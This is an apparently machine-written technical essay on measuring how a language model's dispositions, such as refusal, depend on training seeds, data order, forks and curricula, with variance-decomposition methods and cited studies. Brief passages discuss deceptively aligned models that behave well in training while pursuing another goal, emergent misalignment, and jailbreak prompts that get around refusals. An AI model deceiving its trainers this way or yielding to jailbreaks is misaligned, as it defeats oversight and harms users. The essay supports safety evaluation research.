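# Measuring how far a model's learned dispositions depend on its training path

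## What path dependence of dispositions means and why accuracy does not reveal it

Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model depends on details of the training process, such as the random numbers a run starts from, the order in which it works through the data, and earlier stages of training. Two runs of the same recipe can produce models that score alike on a test but behave differently where the training data left the behaviour open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, changing only the random choices between versions. All the versions agreed with human raters about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had each version rate how similar sentences such as "a doctor is walking"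 were to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". In some versions, the gap between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States at up to 0.7. In others, the correlation was as low as 0.3. A good score on the similarity task did not require a strong link between gender and profession, so training could produce a strong link or a weak one.

That habit comes close to a disposition, meaning a model's stable tendency to behave in one way when it could behave in others. Examples include refusing borderline requests, flattering the user, voicing certain values and pursuing a particular goal. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) calls such tendencies propensities and distinguishes them from capabilities, which are what a model is able to do. How stable propensities are has to be measured. *EigenBench*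 (2025) tested five leading models with each of five personas in the prompt. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. The model therefore has a measurable effect, but the prompt can easily outweigh it, so a comparison between training runs has to hold the prompt fixed.

### Where chance enters training

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run starts with random weights and adjusts them after each batch of training examples to reduce the model's error. A random number generator produces both the initial weights and the shuffled order of the examples (the data order), and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. A replicate run repeats a training run with the same recipe but changes one chosen source of variation, often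 the seed. Developers can also deliberately choose an order or schedule for the data or training stages, called a curriculum.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for one family of models. The developers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, added 50 or 100 billion more to teach the models to handle long documents, and then began post-training. That order is itself a curriculum. Pretraining and post-training are separate runs with separate seeds, so a replicate study has to specify which seeds it varied.

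Three post-training methods matter here, and developers often apply them one after another. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, give their objectives:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. Given a prompt and an example answer, training raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a less preferred one y⁻. It minimizes −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]), where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a fixed reference model, σ the logistic function, and β a setting that controls how far the model moves from the reference. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the reference does.
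- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so, with a penalty for straying from a reference model.

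Under GRPO, an accident of early training can persist because the model learns only from answers it samples. If earlier stages made a behaviour very unlikely, the model may never sample it and so never be rewarded for it. The model also gets no signal about which answer to prefer when every answer in a group earns the same reward.

### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, use "path dependence" to mean how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, including the course that learning takes. In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger used the contrast between high and low path dependence to reason about models that behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. Such a model behaves like a well-aligned one during training, so the training score cannot distinguish them.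 It matters which one the training process tends to find, but researchers understand this poorly.

If path dependence is high, the circuits (working parts of the network) that form early in training shape what comes later, and they differ from run to run. Researchers can then predict the finished model fairly well by examining the half-trained one, and a small early intervention, such as adding a few special training examples, can have lasting effects. But one run is a poor guide to another run of the same recipe, and two laboratories using nearly the same recipe might end up with models that have quite different dispositions.

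Most of this is reversed when path dependence is low. Separate runs produce similar models, so one can learn about a model by studying its replicates or by reasoning about which solutions the training method favours. A check halfway through training may be worthless, because new circuits can replace the old ones late on. In one of the post's scenarios, a safety property looks stable for most of the run and disappears in the last phase.

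This picture assumes that consistency over time and between runs trade off, which Hebbar and Hubinger leave as an open question. Comparing the finished models from several replicate runs measures consistency between runs, but not consistency over time. It can also show whether outcomes vary continuously or fall into a few clusters. For example, half the models might refuse nearly always and half nearly never, which an average over runs would hide.

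A reply under the post argues that path dependence probably varies from one training process to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether machine learning as a whole has it. The reply also argues that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high. Two clearly different models are enough to show that a process is path dependent, but showing low path dependence would require models that are equivalent on practically every input. Agreement across seeds is far from enough, since a seed changes only part of the path.

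### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are new examples from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both settings fit the early data, but the five-day illness peaks with about 23% of the population infectious at once and the ten-day illness with about 40%. The setting a fitting program returns depends on the values it starts from.

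Large neural networks have the same problem, with far more free parameters. A held-out test uses inputs similar to the training data, so accuracy on it is evidence about a disposition only to the extent that the two are connected. For instance, fine-tuning on insecure code gives a model no examples of how to answer an ethical question. If the model still becomes broadly misaligned, which researchers call emergent misalignment, its coding score may not reveal it.

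McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration with language models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples changed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

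McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic test for shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. This often works on MNLI because entailed pairs there tend to share many words. But it fails on subject-object swaps, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". Across the 100 runs, accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the spread over these runs for MNLI and for the HANS sentence types on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

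| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| HANS, relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| HANS, conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| HANS, passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

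The last row shows that runs do not necessarily diverge outside the training distribution. Practically every run made the same mistake, accepting that "The student was stopped by the doctor" entails "The student stopped the doctor".

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to many local minima, settings of the weights that training favors about equally, so which one a run reaches is close to arbitrary. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later result that fits this explanation. Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that handled shared words correctly and the runs that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, with higher error in between, so they look more like two clusters than a continuum.

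All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well might widen the spread. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a pronoun task, accuracy stayed between 0.960 and 0.965, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining seed tended to have similar correlations.

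Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, took this much further with 278 pretraining runs that differed only in seed. The small models learned an artificial task, the geometry of cities on a map, and their final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on lines that mixed the two regions. Accuracy on the mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss and performance on the fine-tuning task were poor predictors of this accuracy. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalized well, and runs that failed on mixed cases fitted the fine-tuning task as well as runs that succeeded. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models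 with fourteen seeds each, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except in borderline models. These models differed in a skill on an artificial task, so the result applies to refusal or flattery only by analogy.

Accuracy can also vary more between training runs than a disposition does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, but the spread in their task scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. Three runs are few, but the pattern would make sense if the training examples determined the language of the reasoning more tightly than its quality.

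### Why dispositions are harder to replicate and score

MNLI and HANS questions have correct answers, but whether a model should refuse a borderline request is often a question of policy, and a model can refuse too much as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the usual curve, on which success rises with ability, with one on which success is likely when the propensity lies within a certain band and less likely on either side. They also warn that a single overall rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Asking the model about itself does not solve the problem, because the dispositions it reports may not carry over to what it does, as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) cautions. Observed behaviour is better evidence but still incomplete. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under a sample of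 conditions are compatible with more than one underlying disposition.

Some of the most important dispositions also rarely show in a model's behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can pass a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Suppose model A misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and its replicate B on one in 100,000. If each model answers 1,000 test prompts, there is about a 90% chance that neither misbehaves and the two look identical. Over a million real requests, A would misbehave about 100 times and B about 10. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, loses resolution when events are rare enough.

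A finite test set also adds noise to measured accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of a standard-size BERT on a paraphrase task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test questions was only 0.21 points. Measurements of dispositions have an additional source of noise, because a chat model usually samples its answers and may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next.

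Another language model often judges whether a free-form answer counts as a refusal, or as misaligned. Judges can do well on plain refusals; for example, the one in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched the human label on 95 of 100 responses. For hate speech, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found disagreement on 13.6% of items, and the rate varied with the model that wrote the text. Errors can also be mostly in one direction. In a check of 500 responses for *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, the judge marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and only 3 unsafe ones as safe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest something legitimate. This kind of error could be mistaken for path dependence. If one seed produces a model that refuses curtly and another produces one that refuses and then explains, the judge will give them different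 rates of unsafe behaviour, even though a human reader would call them equally safe.

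## Choosing what to vary between training runs

A replicate study of a disposition starts with choosing which training stage to repeat, what to change between runs and what to hold fixed. These choices determine which question the study can answer. For example, testing whether a model from the next pretraining run will refuse the same requests requires a different experiment from testing whether the order of two fine-tuning datasets matters.

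### Which stage to repeat

Ten fine-tuning runs from one base model share a single pretraining run, so the differences among them don't show how much chance in pretraining affects the results. That is fine for someone who will never train another base model. A claim about a whole recipe, for example that a certain corpus produces models that refuse more, requires several pretraining runs on that corpus.

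How much each training stage matters depends on the outcome being measured. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the pretraining seed affected answers on the fine-tuning task less than changing the fine-tuning seed did. But measures of bias did shift with the pretraining seed, for example on D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun task. In Chang, Kuo and colleagues' own study of 150 models, the success of a given jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) depended far more on the pretraining run than on the post-training seed.

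A study can also vary a single stage of post-training. In a side experiment, Chang and colleagues started from one SFT model and repeated only the DPO stage with three seeds. Refusal rates differed between seeds by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the prompt set.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

| What changes between runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Does the random starting point matter when the examples come in the same order? |
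| Data order | Does the shuffle matter when the starting weights are the same? |
| Only the hardware's rounding errors | How far apart do runs end up with the same recipe and the same seeds? |
| Curriculum | Does a deliberate order of material or stages change the result by more than random shuffles do? |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) | Would another team with a slightly different setup get the same disposition? |

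In DataDecide, the public collection of pretrained models that Chang and colleagues used, a single seed determines both the initial weights and the data order. Their post-training seed changes only the data order, because their fine-tuning adds no new weights to initialize randomly.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) gave each source of randomness in training its own seed and varied one seed at a time. They trained a small image classifier 100 times per condition. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for random alterations of the training images, and 0.22 for rounding on the GPUs. When all four changed at once, it was 0.26. If the four sources had acted independently, their variances would have added, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47.

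Their explanation is that training is so unstable that almost any disturbance can produce nearly the full variation between runs. Changing one initial weight by the smallest step the computer can represent was enough. So if new data orders produce as much variation as entirely new seeds, that does not show that data order itself causes the variation.

Hyperparameters can change how much training runs vary as well as their average outcome. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that image classifiers were less sensitive to small disturbances when trained with larger batches or a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. The variance between seeds measured under one setup may therefore not hold under another.

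Everything the study does not deliberately vary should stay the same, including the corpus, the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule, the later training stages, the test prompts, the sampling settings, the judge and the type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that settings that force identical results on one GPU architecture do not remove differences between architectures, such as those between Nvidia's H100 and V100. The resulting models can have similar accuracy and still make very different predictions.

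### Nested runs and the variance at each level

In a nested design, researchers pretrain several base models, post-train each one several times and collect several responses from each finished model. Chang and colleagues did this for 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining seeds per corpus, two post-training seeds per base model and 20 responses per prompt.

For a single recipe, suppose there are several base runs, m post-training runs on each, and n passes through the test prompts with each finished model, with one response per prompt in each pass. The score of a pass is

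yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Bᵢ + Pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the recipe's mean, Bᵢ is the effect of base run i, Pᵢⱼ is the effect of post-training run j on that base, and eᵢⱼₖ is the measurement error in pass k. The model assumes that the effects are independent and average zero. Their variances V(B), V(P) and V(e) then come out from the bottom up:

- The variance between passes with the same model, averaged over the models, estimates V(e).
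- The variance between the mean scores of models on the same base, averaged over the bases, estimates V(P) + V(e)/n. Subtracting V(e)/n leaves V(P).
- The variance between the averages of the base runs estimates V(B) + V(P)/m + V(e)/(mn). Subtracting the between-model variance from the previous step, divided by m, leaves V(B).

In an invented example, three base runs have two post-training runs each. The models refuse 60% and 64% of requests on the first base, 70% and 72% on the second, and 50% and 56% on the third. The variance between passes is 20, so with 20 passes the noise in each model's mean has a variance of 1. The variances between models on the same base are 8, 2 and 18, which average 9.3. Subtracting the noise gives a V(P) of about 8.3. The base averages are 62%, 71% and 53%, with a variance of 81, so V(B) is 81 − 9.3/2, or about 76. The base run accounts for 90% of the training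 variance. A researcher with only the second base model would have seen 70% and 72% and might have concluded that the recipe was very stable.

With few runs, the subtraction can give a negative number, which means only that the effect is too small for the design to detect. If the judge consistently mis-scores a model because of its style, the error repeats in every pass and is counted in B or P instead of e. If the post-training runs use seeds 1 and 2 on every base, as Chang and colleagues did, every base gets the same two shuffles. One of those shuffles could raise refusal on every base, and the nested formula has no term for such a shared effect. Using new seeds for each base avoids this problem.

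More passes over the same prompts cannot show what would happen with other prompts. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), released with a public set of repeated BERT pretraining runs, treats the finite test set as a source of uncertainty alongside the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. It estimates the uncertainty from all three with a bootstrap, which resamples the data.

### Crossing initialization with data order

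A pretraining seed usually controls both the initialization and the data order. Researchers can separate their effects by combining every initialization with every data order. A run's score is then the sum of the mean, an effect of its initialization, an effect of its data order, an effect of that particular combination (the interaction), and leftover noise.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used this design for BERT. On each of three tasks, they fine-tuned the model 625 times, once for every combination of 25 initializations of the final classifier and 25 data orders. On a fourth task, they used 15 of each. They concluded that initialization and data order contribute comparably to the variation in performance, even though the classifier holds only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

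Their results also suggest that neither the initialization nor the data order contributes much on its own. On a paraphrase task, the standard deviation was 0.061 over all runs, 0.058 on average among runs with the same initialization, and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Squaring these figures shows that fixing the initialization removes roughly a tenth of the variance, and fixing the data order about 6%. The rest comes from the interaction between the two or from noise that neither seed controls. Separating these would take repeated runs with both seeds the same, but the design has only one run per combination.

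A full grid of pretraining runs would be very expensive, but a two-by-two grid needs only two new runs if two finished runs exist. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model with the initial weights of run 1 and the data order of run 2, and another with the reverse. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference to how similar the models' refusals were.

This null result is tentative. The 95% interval for each effect, about ±0.008 on a correlation scale, accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues left out one base model at a time, they got standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, so a comparison using four base models could easily miss a modest effect. Hardware also differed between the groups being compared. Every pair that shared one factor had one model from the original developers' hardware and one from Chang and colleagues'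 own, while pairs that shared neither factor stayed on one system. A hardware effect could therefore have masked a small benefit of sharing a factor. Chang and colleagues checked for a hardware effect by repeating a whole run from its own seed, and detected none.

### Same-seed reruns

Two runs with identical seeds usually still differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits each operation among thousands of threads and may add their results in a different order on each run.

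Repeating a run with the same seeds measures the variation that would remain even if researchers controlled everything the seeds control. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that test accuracy for image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones. They describe nearly 74% of the standard deviation as nondeterministic. Variation is usually divided among sources by variance, and on that basis the share is about 55%.

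The rerun by Chang and colleagues shows how differences between language model training runs with the same seed grow. In short test runs, the weights differed by about 2.5 parts per million of their size after the first step and by about 2% by step 100. After full pretraining, the rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed, and its refusals were only slightly more similar to the original's than that run's were.

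Such a comparison is useful only if the rerun repeats the original. Chang and colleagues confirmed that the starting weights matched the released ones exactly. They then checked the data order, using the fact that a model has a lower loss on the batches it saw most recently. On the 50 batches before an early checkpoint, smaller released models had a clearly lower loss under the reconstructed order for their own seed than under any other.

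Researchers can often eliminate variation between runs with the same seed by forcing deterministic operations. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), five such runs had identical learning curves. Determinism reduced speed by about 15% with the GPU library that Summers and Dinneen tested. It makes a run repeatable, but a tiny change to the starting weights will still lead to a different result. When nondeterministic runs with the same seed vary nearly as much as runs with different seeds, changing the seed is just one way to get a different run. Other researchers then need the saved weights to recover the model's disposition, because the seed is not enough.

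### Forked runs

Forking a run means copying a partly trained model and training the copies separately. If forks from an early checkpoint vary as much as independent runs, the outcome was not yet fixed at that checkpoint. If forks from a later checkpoint end up alike while independent runs differ, the outcome became fixed between the two checkpoints. The share of variance between runs that is fixed by time t can be estimated as 1 − (variance among forks from t)/(variance among independent runs). This estimate requires forks from several parent runs, since different runs may settle at different times.

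Kwok and colleagues use a stricter version that removes all later randomness:

1. Train a network up to time t.
2. Make two copies and add a small perturbation of chosen size to the weights of one.
3. Finish training both copies with exactly the same data order and other random choices.
4. Measure how different the finished networks are.

Any difference at the end of training then comes from the perturbation. One measure of this difference is the loss barrier, which is the largest value of L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′) for α between 0 and 1. Here L is the training loss, and θ and θ′ are the two networks' final weights. A barrier near zero suggests that the networks lie in the same basin of the loss landscape.

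In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. Perturbations applied 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and by halfway, only perturbations about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. In fine-tuned language models, earlier and larger perturbations again mattered more, but longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Researchers could study a disposition the same way by measuring the difference in, say, refusal rates between runs instead of the barrier, but the two may not become fixed at the same time.

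Other fork experiments suggest a much more gradual process. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, and accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. This is compatible with the early settling that Kwok and colleagues found, because Summers and Dinneen let in new randomness for the rest of training instead of perturbing it once. Networks with no barrier between them can also disagree on individual examples.

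*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures the decline for small character-level language models. It compares how much predictions disagree between forks that see the remaining data in different orders and between fully independent runs. If the forks share the first b units of a training run of length T, the share of disagreement lost is about 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445. Forks that share the first eighth of training therefore lose about a third of the disagreement, and forks that share the first half lose 63%, so more than a third can still arise in the second half. For independent runs, varying both the data order and the initialization produced only about 4% more disagreement than varying the initialization alone.

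Forks can also test a cause, because if the copies start from the same weights and receive different data, a later difference cannot come from their earlier history. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) gives one copy of a model new examples and another the same number of duplicates, which separates the effect of new information from that of a larger training set. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) uses this method to study refusal, forking a 1-billion-parameter model after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each of six branches then trains on 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. All the branches then go through the same SFT and DPO.

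### Order swaps

A difference between two such branches could come from what the text contained or from when the model saw it. An order swap isolates the timing. Both runs train on materials A and B for the same total number of tokens, but one starts with A and the other with B. Lu and colleagues swapped the order of filtered web text and safety text, and refusal persisted better through DPO when the safety text came last.

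A swap holds content and total training equal, but it may change other things. If the learning rate falls during training, whichever material comes last produces smaller updates, so both positions need the same learning-rate schedule. The last material also has a recency advantage, which further training might erase. Following both orders with the same further training, such as the SFT and DPO in this experiment, shows whether the difference lasts. Each order needs several runs, because two runs in the same order would also differ.

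### Low seed variance does not establish path independence

Varying the random seed samples the paths that training normally takes. A deliberate intervention, even a small one, can put training on a path that changing the seed would almost never produce. In the comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one participant was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another offered to take the other side of the bet and described a small two-layer network trained on toy data. Training with an L1 penalty, which favours small weights, gave a different decision boundary from training without one. Applying the penalty for only the first 100 or so steps gave a third boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. Such a lasting effect of a setting that has since returned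 to normal is called hysteresis.

The same commenter argued more generally that changing early training can change the outcome even when varying the seed almost never does. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random initializations lead to the same kind of model, so that seed variance is practically zero. Picking out the exception takes only about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and a simple change to early training can easily supply that much. An ordinary replicate study is far too small to detect an outcome this rare. Even if a disposition never appears in 100 seeds, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 3%.

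The first participant replied that they agreed on the facts but disagreed about what "path dependent" means. On this view, a process is not path dependent if the path makes no difference across the runs it actually generates, even if someone could change the outcome by intervening. Both usages are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Seed variance matters most to a developer who wants to know whether an evaluation of one run applies to the next. The response to interventions matters more if someone might tamper with the training data, or if a developer hopes to instil a disposition early and keep it.

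Image classifiers are a more extreme case than the toy network. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes a network trained first to memorize random labels and then on the true ones. The network reached zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. In a similar experiment, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports that a deliberately bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40% compared with a random start, although both reached 100% accuracy on the training data. No ordinary random seed starts a network with memorized random labels, so measuring variance across seeds would not reveal this effect.

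Both works also show that the damage can be temporary. In the earlier one, it vanished once the researchers used standard techniques, including random alterations of the training images and a penalty on large weights. In the later one, adding noise to the labels during further training brought accuracy to within 1% of the normal level. Whether an intervention's effect lasts therefore depends on the training that follows, so a test should include the later stages a real model would go through. The test also needs reruns with the same seed and no intervention, since two runs would drift apart even without it.

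### When the model shapes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary pretraining, a model's early habits affect its later training data. In GRPO, for example, the model trains on answers it sampled itself. Another commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected this feedback to arise by default in reinforcement learning and to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems.

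The experiments in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* are consistent with this. When GPU rounding was the only source of variation, performance differed little between runs at first, and the gap grew as the agents' experiences and weights diverged. But supervised training also amplifies small differences, so this result does not show how much the feedback adds.

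Replicate reinforcement learning runs cannot hold the data fixed in the usual way, because each model trains on its own answers. Two GRPO runs with the same prompts soon train on different answers. An experimenter could separate the effect of those answers from the effect of other differences between the runs by training a second model on the answers that the first one produced. Chang and colleagues did something comparable for DPO, training every model on the same preference pairs, which were built from another developer's SFT model. They stopped before reinforcement learning, so their results don't cover how a model's own answers affect its later training.

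### Design errors and how to recognize them

Repeating only the stage that needs the least compute is the most tempting shortcut, but it can produce very small error bars on a result that changes with a new base model. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT, DPO and the evaluation with three seeds, but not the pretraining windows that distinguish their branches, so their error bars leave out the chance variation from those windows. LoRA, a common way to reduce the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by training only small add-on matrices, narrows the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found two to four times less disagreement among LoRA runs than among forks from the same checkpoint that updated all the weights.

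Another error is to change the seed and the recipe together, often by accident. One sign is that differences between runs line up with the hardware, the software version or the length of training. At the two smaller sizes that Chang and colleagues tested, some of the released runs had trained past their planned length. These may have had a different learning rate at the checkpoint used for comparison, so the effects of seed and schedule can't be cleanly separated. Chang and colleagues found a worse case when they tried to reproduce another developer's post-training. Their model's refusals correlated with the developer's at 0.81, compared with 0.93 between two of their own seeds. They could tell from the weights that the developer had started from a different checkpoint, because the two SFT models were 4,955 units apart, while changing the seed moved the weights by about 43.

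Dropping failed seeds makes a training process look more consistent than it is. In three of the four tasks that Dodge and colleagues studied, some runs diverged and did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. On two of the tasks, the scores of the best and worst seeds had two separate peaks. Removing the failures would have left one peak and a much smaller spread. Keeping only the best run also hides variation. The best of 625 runs scored 77.3 on an entailment task where earlier reports for the same model gave about 70. Dodge and colleagues also recommend stopping unpromising runs early, which makes sense for finding a good model but not for measuring variation. Gaps in the seed numbers, or fewer models than runs started, suggest that some runs were dropped.

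Choosing prompts after seeing the results can make identical models look different. Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of refusing any prompt, and each responds once to the same 1,000 prompts. On about 250 prompts, the first will comply and the second will refuse. A researcher who reports only these prompts will show a gap of 100 percentage points in refusal rates, which disappears when the models respond again. When Chang and colleagues studied the prompts that most often broke a model, they avoided this problem by using half of the responses to choose the prompts and the other half to score the model. They also registered predictions in advance and listed the analyses they added later, but they overrode one registered rule that required them to stop work and make a diagnosis.

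The same problem arises with seeds. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst of their 25 initializations and data orders and found significant differences on every task. But even among 25 equally good seeds, the best and worst will differ. If the scores were normally distributed, the typical gap would give a p-value of around 0.008 by chance alone. Several of their p-values, such as 0.007 and 0.011 on a grammar task, are about that size. The value of 0.000002 for initialization on the paraphrase task is far smaller, so it is much better evidence that some seeds are better than others.

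## Scoring dispositions and comparing runs

Two runs can get different scores even if training gave both models the same disposition. The models' answers may have differed by chance, or the judge may have treated their styles differently. A replicate study therefore needs a reliable measurement of each model before it can compare them.

### The prompt set

Researchers should settle on the prompts before seeing any answers, and should include some for which the behaviour would be a mistake. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse requests for political persuasion. In their strongest version, the average rate of unsafe answers on three benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of a set of safe requests that look dangerous, up from 2%. If researchers compared replicate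 runs on harmful prompts alone, they could not tell whether a run had produced a model that recognizes harm or one that refuses almost everything.

Prompts that resemble each other carry less information than their number suggests. For example, 1,212 of the jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues used combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, and a template that works on one request tends to work on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such cases:

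SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of prompts, sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts in the same group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It matters when researchers want to generalize to new prompts.

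### How much one model's refusals vary

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals change when the model stays the same. Four open chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Larsen did not retrain the models, so none of this variation comes from the training path.

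Those figures mix temperatures, which a replicate study would hold fixed. Across the five seeds, labels changed on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Flip rates also depend on the number of answers sampled per prompt. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a prompt, a set of five answers will contain both outcomes 23% of the time, and a set of 20 answers 64% of the time. Each prompt's compliance rate is easier to compare between studies because its expected value does not change with the number of answers.

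Most of the unstable prompts were borderline. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. The choice of prompts therefore affects how many samples a study needs.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of five answers 90.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 98.7% of the time at temperature 0. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the single answer was one of the five.

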